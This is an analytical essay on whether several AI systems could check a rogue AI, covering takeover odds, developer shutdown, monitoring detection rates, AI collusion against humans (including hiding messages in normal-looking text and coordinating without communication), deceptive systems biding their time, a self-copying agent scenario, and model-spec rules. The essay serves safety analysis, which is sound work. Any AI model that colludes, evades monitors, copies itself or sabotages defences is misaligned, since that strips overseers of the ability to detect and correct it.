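The AI researcher Matthew Barnett thinks a single system is unlikely to get so far ahead. He observes that wealth, company revenue and national power are all unequally distributed, but one holder rarely has more than 80% of the total. Hendrycks draws the opposite lesson from similar distributions, pointing out that eight billionaires own as much as the poorer half of humanity. Barnett's 80% threshold seems too high, because by the calculation above, a system with 40% of all power would defeat the rest if only half of them resisted. Shares of that size are common in concentrated industries.

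Barnett also argues that a system able to take over might not want to. War wastes resources and can be lost, so AI systems with different values would usually do better by trading and compromising under a system of laws. Those laws would develop from present ones, and people might keep their property and legal rights even after AI systems had become much more powerful. If people are easy to defeat, they pose little threat, so a system has little to gain by defeating them. Barnett accepts that some AI systems will eventually coordinate much better than people do, but he expects this ability to grow gradually and to be only modestly above the human level when people hand over control. He puts the chance of a catastrophic takeover in the next 50 years at perhaps 10%.

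*How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, shows what such laws might look like. It discusses "A-corps", companies through which AI systems could hold assets and trade. More rewarding lawful trade would make defection relatively less attractive. A-corps that profited from trade would have their own reasons to thwart rogue AI systems, and courts could confiscate the assets of an A-corp that misbehaved. A deceptive AI system might bide its time and use an A-corp to gather resources before turning on people. The paper replies that such a system would seek resources even without A-corps, in ways that were harder to see.

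*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) objects that bargains generally last when both sides need them. Predators, for example, would starve if they exterminated their prey. AI systems might not need people in this way, because developers design them to do the work that people do, so the paper finds invasive species a better comparison. This objection weakens Barnett's case for the safety of people more than his case for order among AI systems, because a few AI systems of similar strength could keep to laws that protected them well but gave people poor protection.

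A legal order also has to cope with systems that prefer to fight. Saklakov conjectures that, among several AI systems, some conflict is unavoidable if even one gains at least as much from confrontation as from cooperation. If each of five systems had an independent 10% chance of being in that position, the chance that at least one was would be 41%. Barnett could reasonably answer that a system that starts a conflict may not win it, and that the others would still want to enforce rules they profit from. But this answer relies on enforcement, which again raises the problem of who acts and when.

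### Shutdown by the defector's own developer

A defector could face opposition even without any agreement among AI systems. Its developer could shut it down, potential victims could each defend themselves with whatever model they had, or governments could compel companies to act.

The developer is usually best placed to act quickly, because it can stop its own servers without a competitor's consent. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes the central system the company now has for halting its models. But Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) notes that there is "no single plug to pull", since a powerful AI system runs across many computers. A developer also cannot shut down copies on other people's machines.

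AI systems cannot stop a defector if they don't know that it has defected. According to Axios, Anthropic tested its automated monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, with ten trials of each. The monitor caught eight attacks in every trial, missed 20 in every trial, and caught the other 12 in only some trials, so its overall detection rate must have been between 23% and 47%. Anthropic designed these attacks for the test, so the rate for real misbehaviour could be quite different.

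Carlsmith expects detection to get harder as systems improve, because a more capable system can better predict which behaviour people will notice. People might then see fewer failures even though the systems were no safer. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) reports that experts disagree about whether people would detect a misaligned system before it was in control.

An optimist can reply that staying hidden may force a system to grow slowly, which would give everyone else more time. Carlsmith notes that manufacturing and scientific research require a lot of infrastructure, which other people can see.

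Fear of bad publicity is a smaller obstacle to shutdown, since a developer can stop its system without telling anyone. That silence does more harm once copies of the system have spread, because the owners of other computers won't know what to search for. The problem is worse still if the developer wrongly trusts its system, because then it won't want to shut the system down.

### Self-defence by potential victims

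Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin has made the fullest recent case for self-defence, in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). He objects that the *AI 2027* scenario gives the leading AI system enormous powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly where they are. If the strongest AI can cover fields with factories by 2030, he argues, the second-strongest can fit buildings with air filters and virus sensors. He estimates that cleaner air, rapid testing and stronger immunity could together cut the spread of airborne diseases by a factor of 10 to 20. He also expects software developers with good bug-finding agents to remove flaws before release, and he wants individuals to have their own AI to help them resist manipulation.

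These defences would not have to be perfect. Buterin thinks that a high chance of even partial failure would deter a system that already had a powerful position to lose. In the earlier example from Saklakov's model, with a 1% risk of shutdown at each step, cooperation was worth about half as much as a guaranteed seizure of control. If a failed attempt earns nothing, an attempt is worthwhile only when its chance of success is above about 51%, even if trying brings no other losses. The deterrent is much weaker for a system that expects people to replace it soon. At a 5% risk of shutdown per step, a 17% chance of success is enough.

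Buterin's argument has three preconditions:

- Local authorities that the attacker does not control must run physical security.
- The attacker must be unable to disable everyone's defences at once by hacking.
- It must not control information so thoroughly that nobody bothers to prepare.

He thinks people could meet all three, but admits that he is more optimistic about computer security than most experts in the field.

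Self-defence works comparatively well against a defector that hides or whose developer keeps quiet. Fixing a security flaw keeps out an intruder whether or not anyone knows that the intruder is an AI system. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a forum post, adds that safeguards able to stop a superintelligence would also stop a rogue state or a company using an obedient one. Defences can also be set up before an attack, without waiting for a government.

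OpenAI now argues along similar lines. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026), the company's chief scientist, writes that people will need powerful, aligned AI to secure infrastructure and protect against rogue agents in real time, though he warns against using this need to excuse recklessness. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes the present as a "defender's window", in which AI gives defenders a meaningful but perhaps temporary advantage. OpenAI sells the kind of AI it recommends to defenders, which is a reason to treat its confidence with some caution.

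An organisation that only defends itself leaves the attacker free to target others. *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* notes that defensive AI must obey the law while an attacking system can ignore it, so a company that repels an intrusion usually cannot pursue the intruder into other people's computers. If the defector attacked 1,000 organisations and each had a 99% chance of repelling it, about ten would still be breached, and whether that mattered would depend on what those ten controlled.

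In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2025), lead author of *AI 2027*, raises the more basic problem that the only superintelligent systems might be misaligned, and could then quietly neglect whichever defences would stop them. In the same online discussion, the researcher Tom Davidson suggested asking the AI system for its 50 most promising defensive projects, getting a separate list from human experts, and being suspicious if the AI system had missed a very good idea. Kokotajlo doubted that a company's employees could tell sabotage from ordinary disagreement about priorities. A system from another developer might be a better comparison than the human experts if it did not have the same flaw.

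The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky questioned whether people would build the defences in time. If defensive AI naturally keeps ahead, he asked, why had nobody already built an AI system to talk people out of psychosis brought on by chatbots? His challenge is fair, but defenders have a better record in software security. Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI, observes that software developers now have to use AI to find and fix flaws fast enough. Companies have a strong commercial reason to do that, but a much weaker one to prepare for harms that fall mainly on other people.

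### Government orders

Governments are most useful against a developer that wants to conceal a failure. They can demand its records, order a shutdown and give other companies legal protection to help. Carlsmith expects serious incidents to lead to product recalls, new laws and international agreements, and thinks that a frightening enough failure could prompt worldwide restrictions that now seem impossible. As a precedent, he cites the decline of nuclear power in countries such as the United States after well-known accidents.

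That kind of response may take years, although Carlsmith notes that governments and companies can decide on a recall quickly. Smith and colleagues report that some participants in the RAND exercises thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once rogue agents had spread as far as they had in the scenario. The participants prioritized faster analysis of AI and computer incidents, more resilient infrastructure and a detailed plan, all of which a government would need before the crisis.

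Governments would probably do more to stop a fast defector through rules set in advance than through emergency orders. OpenAI wants governments to require developers, deployers and users to secure the systems they control. Such a rule also offers some protection against a hidden defector, while an emergency order does not, because officials would not know whom to give it to.

### Why several developers may be safer than one

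Commercial rivalry discourages companies from funding a joint defence, but it also gives them a reason to look for and publicise each other's failures. Exposing a competitor's system takes far fewer resources than fighting it. A company that does so may invite scrutiny of its own products, so competitors might all prefer to keep quiet. But silence is harder to maintain among several companies than inside one, and outside researchers have less reason to keep quiet. The nonprofit METR spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring system and, Axios reports, found several previously unknown vulnerabilities.

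AI systems might have a similar motive. A commenter on Buterin's essay suggested that one misaligned system might help people defeat two others in return for a larger share of future resources than a three-way split would give it. Another commenter, Thane Ruthenis, replied that people could not verify or enforce a bargain with a superintelligence. This objection is weaker if the system only hands over evidence that people can check for themselves.

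Separate development may also prevent one flaw from disabling every defender. *Preventing the apocalypse with power distribution theory*, a forum post, describes several independently built AI systems that audit one another. It argues that none of them has to be perfectly aligned as long as their failures are not perfectly correlated. In Anthropic's test, ten attempts with the same monitor never caught 20 of the 40 attacks. If a second company's monitor also missed half of the attacks, but independently of the first, about ten would remain undetected, whereas all 20 would remain if it had the same blind spots. The second company would also need access to the first one's records, which competitors rarely give each other.

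Under the post's safeguard, significant actions would require several systems to agree, so more than half of them would have to go wrong to cause a catastrophe. If five systems each had an independent 20% chance of going wrong, there would be about a 6% chance that at least three did. The safeguard protects decisions that people have already arranged for the systems to make jointly, but it does little against a defector, which would act without seeking the others' agreement.

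It is uncertain how independent the systems would be. Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, wrote in reply to Buterin that even thousands of companies would be training AI with similar methods and data. He pointed out that contaminated training data has already caused one AI system to act like another. Barnett expects more variety, because companies train their models separately and then adapt them in different ways. Neither gives a figure for how often the same deception would work on several developers' systems, and the case for independence depends heavily on that figure.

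### How close the defenders must be

Independent defenders also have to be strong enough to stop a defector. Buterin accepts that defence is unrealistic if one actor gets very far ahead. He told the 80,000 Hours podcast that if every AI system grows exponentially, the ratios of power between them stay the same, but if growth is faster than exponential, a small lead keeps growing.

Suppose that a leader is three months ahead of four equal rivals. If capability doubles every six months, the leader is always about 1.4 times as strong as each rival. If the leader's capability is instead proportional to 1/(T − t), where t is the present date and T is the date at which growth would become infinite, the leader is 1 + 3/(T − t) times as strong as each rival, with time in months.

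| Months until T | Advantage with exponential growth | Advantage with faster growth |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 1.4 times | 1.1 times |
| 6 | 1.4 times | 1.5 times |
| 3 | 1.4 times | 2 times |
| 1 | 1.4 times | 4 times |

With exponential growth, the four rivals together always stay stronger than the leader. With the faster growth, the leader matches their combined strength one month before T, or two months before T if its lead is six months. Real growth would meet limits long before it became infinite, but it could still follow this pattern for a while.

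Kokotajlo thinks that a six-month lead would probably be too large for defenders to overcome. He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the leader. But at least one of them would also need an aligned system, and he expects the extra alignment work to delay a company by more than three months. Davidson replied that a takeover and the spread of physical defences would both take years, so a six-month delay seems tolerable. If he is right, one developer that solves alignment could help protect everyone, and he sees this as a reason not to merge all the companies into a single project. His answer is more convincing for an attack that needs factories and weapons than for one that works through software.

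Planned Obsolescence notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have been within a few months of each other for the last couple of years. But deliberately keeping them level would be difficult, and a closer race would leave each company less time for safety work. *Could a company overpower nations*, a post from the same blog, proposes requiring companies to sell any model they use internally, so that customers could defend themselves with AI as strong as the leader's. This would help against a company that misused an obedient system, but if the system were misaligned, customers would be relying on copies with the same flaw.

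## The view that AI systems free to act together are the greater danger

Hendrycks wants AI systems to be able to restrain one another, but he warns that it would be catastrophic if they colluded against people. Other writers think collusion is the more likely outcome. If AI systems could organise against a defector without their principals, they could also organise against the principals, so on this view the delay that separate control causes is worth accepting. Most of the argument comes from online forums and is about whether such alliances would form. Its supporters have written much less about the harm a slow defence would allow.

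### Why rivals might protect each other

The argument starts with several AI systems of similar ability, none of which shares people's goals and which probably don't share each other's. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans*, a forum post, rejects the hope that people could use those differences to turn the systems against each other by rewarding each one for exposing the rest. It argues that any reward people could offer would be small next to a share of everything people now control, and that even rivals that distrust each other can work this out. Yudkowsky makes the same point about 20 systems far more intelligent than people. He thinks it is hubris to expect them to betray each other when each would do better by cooperating.

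The AI researcher Paul Christiano gives a simple example in *On heterogeneous objectives*. Two agents each have a chance to steal a cookie every day. A successful theft is worth 1 to the thief, but if the other agent stops it, the thief loses 2 and the other agent gains 1. If both agents can commit to interfering only when the other does, both will steal every day, even though these incentives seem to rule out theft.

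Two agents can keep a truce, in which each lets the other steal, without a binding commitment if the game repeats. An agent that breaks the truce gets 2 that day, 1 from its own theft and 1 from stopping its rival's. If the rival then stops every later theft, neither steals again and the agent gets nothing more. Keeping the truce earns 1 a day. For an agent that values each day at a fraction δ of the day before, the truce is worth 1/(1 − δ), which is more than 2 whenever δ is above a half.

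Even if designers let the agents meet only once, the agents might still reach a truce by talking, reading each other's reasoning or knowing how the other thinks. Each precaution blocks one route to a truce, but the agents still have the same motive to look for another.

### Agreement without communication

*A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* argues that AI systems could form an alliance even without exchanging messages. It reasons that for any goal and situation, some action is best, so AI systems will think more alike as they get better at reasoning. A very capable system could then predict the others by examining its own reasoning, much as a person could predict an exact copy of themselves. It would conclude that if it chose to conspire and share the gains fairly, the others would too, and that if it planned to cheat, so would they. People would be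 left out because they and the AI systems could not predict each other well enough.

The post compares this to two criminals who know each other well and have agreed to say they were at a café. When questioned separately, they may invent the same details about what they ate, but a third suspect whom they barely know will tell a different story.

The criminals in this comparison had usually agreed on the café beforehand. Two AI systems that reason identically may still reach different conclusions if they have different evidence, and they would also have to choose the same way of dividing the gains out of many that look fair. Perhaps extremely capable systems could coordinate despite these obstacles, but the argument gives little reason to expect it of systems only somewhat better than people.

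The post also describes more ordinary ways AI systems could act together. They could hide messages in normal-looking text or code, or inspect each other's code and jointly build a successor that pursues a weighted mixture of their goals. But the post relies mainly on the claim that powerful parties can negotiate with each other faster and more often than weaker parties can negotiate with them. In its main example, a tribe tries to play two colonial powers off against each other. The powers hate one another, but they meet constantly, recognize the scheme and agree on terms that leave the tribe out.

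A commenter objected that this is poor history, because colonial powers fought each other repeatedly and local peoples took sides. In North America the Cherokee fared much better than the Pequot or the Susquehannock, and the commenter thought their choice of allies was probably part of the reason. So weaker parties can sometimes gain from a rivalry, although the objection doesn't show that they usually do.

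### Dai on low-cost coordination

In *trade or merge?* (2008), the computer engineer Wei Dai gives a more general reason to expect AI alliances. Dai starts with two companies that want to cooperate. If they trade, they have to bargain, enforce contracts and act without knowing everything the other knows. If they merge, they avoid some of these problems but find it harder to make managers and staff serve the owners. Dai suggested that merging might suit AI systems much better than companies, since two AI systems could create a new one to act for them both.

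He later argued that AI systems will probably coordinate more easily and on a larger scale than people can. In his view, people often fail to cooperate because they cannot enforce a deal, even when they can agree on one. In an example from the discussion of his argument, country A would win a war against country B with 90% probability, and the war would cost each side $1 trillion. Both would save money by instead rolling a ten-sided die that gave A the same 90% chance. But if A lost the roll, it could attack anyway, which would raise its overall chance of conquering B to 99%. B therefore has no reason to agree to the roll. Two AI systems could avoid this problem by merging, because neither would then exist separately to break the agreement.

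Dai argues that AI systems able to merge would not need laws to keep the peace. This weakens the economist Robin Hanson's suggestion, similar to Barnett's, that people could prosper among far more capable robots if the robots kept the peace among themselves with the same laws that protected people. Dai also points out that an AI system that lets people shut it down or change it could hardly merge with one that does not. The systems under the best human control would then be the worst at forming coalitions, a problem for any plan that relies on them to oppose a defector together.

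Dai's critics doubt that AI systems will have goals in a form that another system could read or combine. Software that can copy itself elsewhere may also be able to break a promise and escape punishment more easily than a person can. Dai replies that designers can try many more kinds of mind than evolution did, and that competition will favour those that cooperate well. This seems plausible over a long period, but it gives little indication of when AI systems will gain this ability. *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022) says it is hard to predict how long AI systems will take to adopt anything close to a single shared goal. People may keep some bargaining power until then.

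### Karnofsky on the balance of power

Holden Karnofsky, who has written a series of essays on AI risk, argues that spreading AI systems among many companies and governments gives little protection against a takeover if the systems have different goals from people and are willing to coordinate. The relevant comparison is then between the combined numbers and resources of all the AI systems and those of humanity. He estimates that the computing power used to train the first human-level system could run several hundred million copies of it for a year, a number equal to about 5–10% of the world's working-age population.

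Karnofsky assumes for the sake of argument that AI systems coordinate, so he shows what they could achieve together, not how likely they are to do so. He adds that people planning a revolt mostly avoid isolated, hopeless attacks and wait until they can act together. A long period of good behaviour by AI systems would therefore be weak evidence that they could not form a coalition.

Even a partial coalition would change the balance. In the earlier calculation, a defector with a share x of all power faced systems holding a fraction f of the rest. If systems holding another fraction g bandwagon, the opposition succeeds only when

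f(1 − x) > x + g(1 − x), or x < (f − g)/(1 + f − g).

When half of the power the defector doesn't hold opposes it, the defector needs a third of all power to win. If another quarter of that remaining power supports the defector, it needs only a fifth. If as much power joins the defector as resists it, the opposition cannot win.

### Whether the allies would betray each other

Some participants in these debates think such coalitions would break up. They argue that almost any long-term goal is easier to reach with more power, so two systems with different goals would each want control of everything and would turn on the other once strong enough.

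Two AI systems that would later compete for control could still cooperate against people first. If control of everything is worth 1 to each system and any other outcome is worth 0, both get 0 if people shut them down. If they defeat people and then toss a coin for control, each can expect 0.5. Only systems with exactly opposed goals would have nothing to gain, such as one that wanted as many paperclips as possible and one that wanted as few as possible. If one system betrayed the other after people had lost, it would be too late to help people.

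The objection is stronger if people still have power to offer, because an AI system could then join them against its rival. Conflicting goals alone don't make a system more likely to ally with another AI system than with people. The case for AI alliances also needs Dai's premise that AI systems can predict or bind each other better than they can predict or bind people.

It also matters whether all the systems are misaligned. A commenter on the forum post expected partly aligned systems to unite around their shared concern for people, while misaligned ones united out of necessity, as the Axis powers did in the Second World War. The partly aligned systems' errors might even cancel out. If two systems wanted to keep people alive, but one wanted to remove their pleasure and the other wanted to increase it, they could compromise by leaving it alone. The wartime comparison is imperfect, since the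 Soviet Union did much of the fighting against Germany and hardly shared its allies' values. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026), a blog post, concludes that other AI systems could contain a single rogue if attack had no large advantage over defence and enough of them were aligned, but that competition might gradually make aligned systems less so.

### Drexler on preventing collusion

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, thinks people can design AI systems so that collusion fails. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, he divides a large task among systems that compete to propose plans, systems that criticise them, systems that carry out small steps and systems that monitor the work. People choose the plan, and the monitors report to people. Drexler argues that collusion is hard in these conditions:

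- Many systems would have to take part, and one that refused could ruin the plot.
- The systems have different training histories, information and objectives.
- Each can communicate only through a few channels that people have chosen.
- Each handles a problem once, without remembering earlier ones or knowing much about its situation.

A rough calculation shows how much the number of systems and the differences between them could matter. Suppose n systems could try to seize everything and share it equally. They have a 50% chance of success if none of them warns people and no chance if any does. Each partner keeps the secret with probability 0.9. If the partners decide independently, joining is worth 0.5 × 0.9^(n − 1)/n of everything to each system. If they reason so alike that each can count on the others to choose as it does, joining is worth 0.5/n.

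| Systems in the plot | Value of joining if they decide independently | Value of joining if they all decide alike |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 22.5% | 25% |
| 5 | 6.6% | 10% |
| 10 | 1.9% | 5% |
| 20 | 0.3% | 2.5% |

If people could credibly promise a system 3% of everything for exposing the plot, it would do better to report its nine partners if they were independent, but not if they thought as it does. A promise of 0.1% would be too little in every case. The reward includes what the system gains by not being part of a failed plot, so a high chance of detection helps people even if they have little to offer.

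Critics of Drexler's proposal point out that copies of one model may collude, that language models learn from much of the same text, and that companies put their models on the internet, where they are hard to isolate. Drexler replies that designers should treat several copies of a model as a single source of information. He also says he only has to show that some safe arrangement exists, so an example of an unsafe one doesn't refute him.

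Drexler's reply works for a set of systems that one careful organisation designs. It is less reassuring about systems that rival companies build separately and sell to anyone, because nobody chooses the whole set. Yudkowsky concedes that fairly weak systems might fail to cooperate, but asks what people would do with them before stronger ones arrived. Drexler would use them to plan and build defences, so that later systems would have less power to exploit.

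Christiano was also not convinced that collusion is hard to prevent. The standard training method adjusts a model little by little to score better on the examples it meets. Under ideal conditions, the trained model does about as well on those examples as any fixed alternative would have. Christiano inferred that if developers score an agent on each chance to stop a theft, it will learn to stop the theft, even when a truce would have served it better later. This protection is weaker if developers reward an agent for its results over a long task, because it can then learn that a truce improves those results.

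The argument that AI systems would ally with each other therefore depends on their being capable, having long-term goals that conflict with people's, and having both some way to trust each other and enough memory or contact to use it. Drexler's argument depends on people controlling what each system knows and whom it can reach, and continuing to do so even when looser arrangements are cheaper or more useful.

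### The same freedom serves both purposes

Drexler's precautions would also hinder collective opposition. AI systems that fight a defector together have to recognise it, share evidence and act at the same time. They need communication, memory and knowledge of each other to do this, all of which would also help them conspire.

In the five-system illustration, when each system needed two approvals and four systems had to act, the chance of a sufficient response was 41%. If the systems could act without approval and always did so, it would be 100%. With a 10% chance that some system defects seriously, this freedom would prevent an unanswered defection in 5.9% of cases. If a hostile coalition would do as much harm as an unanswered defector, the freedom is worth granting only if it adds less than 5.9 percentage points to the chance of such a coalition. When one defender is enough, the chance of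 a response is 99.4% with two approvals still required, and the limit falls to 0.06 points.

The preference for slow, separate control is easiest to defend when a single developer can stop the defector, and much harder when stopping it takes several. However, a coalition of the most capable systems would probably do more harm than one defector, which lowers the limits.

Another problem with a ban on joint action is that misaligned systems would ignore it and coordinate if they could, while well-behaved systems waited for permission. A ban alone would therefore mostly slow the defence. To restrain both kinds of system, developers would have to withhold the means of acting together, such as private channels to other companies' systems and passwords for machines the systems don't need to use.

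### Limits that might separate opposition from collusion

Some permissions help far more against a defector than they would help a hostile coalition.

| Permission | Use against a defector | Use to a hostile coalition |
|---|---|---|
| Report evidence to people | Alerts people, who still have to act | Small, apart from false accusations |
| Refuse a suspect system's requests | Denies it help at once | Very small |
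| Repair or isolate its own principals' machines | Protects those machines quickly | Moderate, since it could lock people out |
| Plan privately with other AI systems | Speeds up a joint response | Large |
| Attack machines elsewhere | May remove the defector's copies | Large |

The most attractive of these limits is to let AI systems report other systems but not attack them. A system can report without contacting any other AI system, and people can check the evidence before acting on it. One report may also be enough. If each of ten conspiring systems had an independent 10% chance of warning people, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 65%. If they all made the same decision, it would be only 10%.

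An AI system that is allowed to report misbehaving peers won't necessarily do so, and experiments on how AI systems treat such peers give some evidence about whether it would. In *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, Karnofsky warns that an AI auditor might hide the most important problems if that served its own aims. He suggests training some systems only to find and repair security flaws, and rewarding each one for flaws that the others missed. A system that left a flaw open for later use would then lose its reward and risk another system finding the flaw first. The same method might work for reports about other AI systems if developers rewarded only accusations they could confirm. Otherwise, a group of misaligned systems could accuse an honest one and persuade people to shut it down.

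Reporting helps people notice a defector sooner, but it does not help them agree on a response any faster. Developers could reduce that second delay by letting a system act immediately on machines that its own principals control. A bank's AI system could cut the bank's network off from a suspect server within seconds and leave the server itself to people. The bank could check afterwards which machines its system had touched, which is much easier than checking why it acted. But this would do little against a defector that had already spread to thousands of neglected computers, because somebody would still need permission to enter those computers and remove it.

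## What developers' rules allow an AI system to do about another one

The rules that developers write for their models largely determine how many approvals a defensive step needs. Several developers now publish these rules in documents called model specifications. Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026) point out in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* that little independent guidance exists for writing them, so developers have mostly had to work out their own.

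Anthropic published the current rules for its model Claude, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), on 21 January 2026. The constitution is meant to teach Claude good judgement. It explains the reasons for its guidance and includes a small number of absolute prohibitions. It covers Anthropic's general-access models. Some of the company's specialised models don't fully fit it, so a model built for security work might have different permissions.

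OpenAI released the latest version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI explains that it wants models to use good judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new text with the old one in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found them similar in philosophy and practice. He thinks OpenAI still relies on rules of action, while Anthropic emphasises character.

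Google appears not to have published anything comparable for its Gemini models. In a February progress report, Google (2026) describes how it reviews launches and monitors its products for misuse. Electron Libre's *Gemini* (2026) contrasts this procedural approach with Claude's constitution. Google's procedures may well be strict, but outsiders cannot learn from them what a Gemini agent should do when it meets a rogue agent.

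All of these rules describe intended behaviour. Anthropic warns that Claude may not always live up to its constitution, and KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

### What a model may do

Suppose that a model notices another company's AI system misbehaving. Anthropic and OpenAI give broadly similar answers about what it may do next.

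| Question | Claude (January 2026) | GPT (October 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Must it report? | Yes, to its own principals, even if they haven't asked | It should flag evidence of misalignment, but it is unclear whether this covers other companies' systems |
| May it contact outsiders? | In effect, only if a principal authorises it | Only within its instructions |
| May it refuse to cooperate with the other system? | Yes | Yes |
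| May it attack the other system without instructions? | No | No |
| What if operator and developer disagree? | Anthropic sets the limits and the operator can narrow them | OpenAI sets the limits and the operator can narrow them |

Anthropic has the clearer rule on reporting. It wants Claude to tell its principals about rogue behaviour by any AI system, including other copies of Claude. Mowshowitz welcomes a new section in OpenAI's rules under which GPT should flag any evidence of misalignment or compromised oversight, and KIberblick adds that GPT should make errors and risks visible and not evade monitoring, correction or shutdown. Most of this concerns people's control over GPT itself. A GPT agent could reasonably either apply it to another company's agent or decide that the other agent was somebody else's responsibility.

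Neither company encourages its model to go to outsiders. Anthropic wants Claude, for now, to practically rule out reporting severe human misconduct to outside parties unless a principal has authorised it. This rule doesn't strictly cover misconduct by a rogue AI system, but Anthropic's doubts about Claude's judgement apply there too. In the October 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) listed "staying within bounds" among the ways to limit the harm from a model's mistakes, and told the model not to make itself an enforcer of law or morality, for example by whistleblowing.

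The rules on refusing to help another AI system are much simpler. Anthropic classes another AI agent as a "non-principal" unless that agent has a recognised role in directing Claude's work. Askell and colleagues write that Claude should be courteous to such agents but doesn't have to follow their instructions, and may treat them with suspicion if they show ill intent. Claude should treat any instruction in a document, web page or message from another agent as information. If Claude follows these rules, a defecting system cannot recruit it just by telling it to help, and an honest system that has found a defector cannot order it to join the defence.

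An AI agent sometimes has authority over another. When one copy of Claude directs other copies on parts of a task, it acts as their operator or user, so it could tell a misbehaving copy to stop. Anthropic describes this arrangement only for copies of Claude, and says it will probably give more detailed guidance on work that involves several AI models.

If Claude attacked another system on its own initiative, it would be acting outside human oversight, which Anthropic ranks above Claude's other values. The absolute prohibitions don't create an exception. They limit Claude's own actions, so it can always obey all of them by doing nothing, and they give it no general mission to prevent harm. For example, Claude must never help anyone build a biological weapon, but that rule doesn't permit it to break into a laboratory's computers to stop somebody else from building one.

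OpenAI has added a rule that affects joint action more directly. GPT should not get around a restriction by delegating the forbidden step or acting indirectly. If a GPT agent may not enter another company's server, it also may not ask a less restricted AI system to do so. GPT must also treat the side effects of its actions as real, even when a task looks like a test, unless someone has explicitly told it otherwise, so it may not disable a stranger's server because it thinks the situation is probably a simulation.

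### When operator and developer disagree

Askell and colleagues compare an operator to a business owner who hires a worker from a staffing agency. The owner gives the instructions, but the agency's rules of conduct come first. OpenAI divides authority in much the same way. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, the businesses that build on its models direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the work within the limits set by both. OpenAI calls these businesses "developers", but they correspond to operators.

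An operator can forbid a defensive step that the developer would allow, though it cannot authorise an attack that the developer forbids. Anthropic asks Claude to follow restrictive instructions if a legitimate business could plausibly have a reason for them, even an unstated one. The constitution's example is an airline that tells its customer-service assistant not to discuss the weather, presumably because customers might take its remarks as official advice about delays. A bank could similarly tell a Claude agent never to disconnect a supplier's system, and the agent would normally comply.

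The developer and the operator can therefore each veto most active defence, and the user may be able to as well. In the earlier illustration with five systems, where four had to act, the chance of a sufficient response was 41% if each system needed two approvals and 20% if each needed three. A system needs no approval to refuse to help a defector or to report one to the people in charge. Even when everyone approves, a developer's safety filters may block defensive work, as they did for defenders in the Hugging Face intrusion.

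If Anthropic genuinely asks Claude to pause, Claude should comply even if it disagrees, because stopping is rarely harmful and people need to be able to stop an AI system. During an attack, though, a pause might do a lot of harm. Claude should be suspicious of unverified messages that claim to come from Anthropic, but it can be less wary of those that ask for more caution. A defecting system could try to exploit this by sending defenders forged instructions to stand down. Developers could reduce the danger by giving models a secure way to verify such messages.

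### Why developers restrict independent action

Anthropic's main reason is that it cannot be sure its training has worked. A version of Claude could have harmful values or mistaken beliefs without Claude or anyone else knowing. Askell and colleagues therefore want Claude to respect human oversight even when it is confident that it is right. A well-meaning system that has correctly identified a defector and a system with distorted values that has picked the wrong target will both be confident. People can't yet reliably tell these systems apart, so a rule that let confident systems attack would allow both to do so.

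OpenAI puts more weight on who has the right to decide. Its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains why models should not pursue humanity's benefit on their own initiative. Mowshowitz quotes a related warning in the new Spec that a model which "privately decides" what future society should choose would undermine human agency. On this reasoning, even a model with excellent judgement should give people the relevant facts and let them choose.

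Both companies also worry about manipulation. Anthropic favours firm rules where a lack of them would give people a reason to manipulate the model. OpenAI now lists manipulation by third parties among its main categories of risk. In a conflict among AI systems, a defector could plant false logs that made an honest system look like the aggressor, and so trick defenders into destroying each other. A rule that only let defenders report such evidence would give people a chance to check the logs before anyone attacked.

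Scale is another reason for caution, because all copies of a model share the same parameters and so tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose that 100,000 copies each examine one suspicious event a day, that one event in a million involves a real defector, and that the model wrongly sees a defector in one harmless event in a thousand. The copies would raise about 100 false alarms a day and encounter a real defector about once every ten days. If they attacked after every alarm, they would hit roughly 1,000 innocent systems for each real defector. Many errors might also occur at once, because a routine software update that resembled self-copying could mislead every copy that saw it on the same day.

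These are strong reasons to forbid independent attacks, but weaker reasons to stop a model from sending a warning outside its company. Another developer's security staff could review 100 false reports a day without any servers going down. They might overlook a real warning among them, and a report could reveal a customer's private data, but developers could deal with both problems by limiting what a report contains and requiring the model to attach its evidence.

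All these arguments also assume that people can respond before the damage spreads. Anthropic says its priority on oversight suits the current period of AI development, so it may give Claude more freedom later. It also accepts that unhelpfulness is never automatically safe. The constitution doesn't set a numerical limit on delay, and choosing one would be hard without knowing how fast a defector could grow.

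### An agent that copies itself

Suppose a freight company uses a Claude agent to maintain its servers and a GPT agent, supplied by a software firm, to plan deliveries. One night the Claude agent finds that the planning agent has copied its own program, notes and passwords to rented servers that nobody authorised.

The GPT model would probably still be on computers that OpenAI controls or rents, because customers normally use it over the internet. The copies would need that service to run, so OpenAI could stop them all by blocking the accounts they used, while the freight company could delete only the copies it found. If the planning agent used an open-weight model, it could take the model with it, and no developer could switch the model off.

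Claude's first duty is to tell the freight company what it has seen. In the meantime, it can refuse any request from the planning agent. If its maintenance job already includes isolating faulty machines, it can cut off the company's own affected server, but otherwise it should ask. Anthropic gives similar advice about ordinary programming. When Claude notices other bugs while fixing one, it should point them out but not necessarily fix them.

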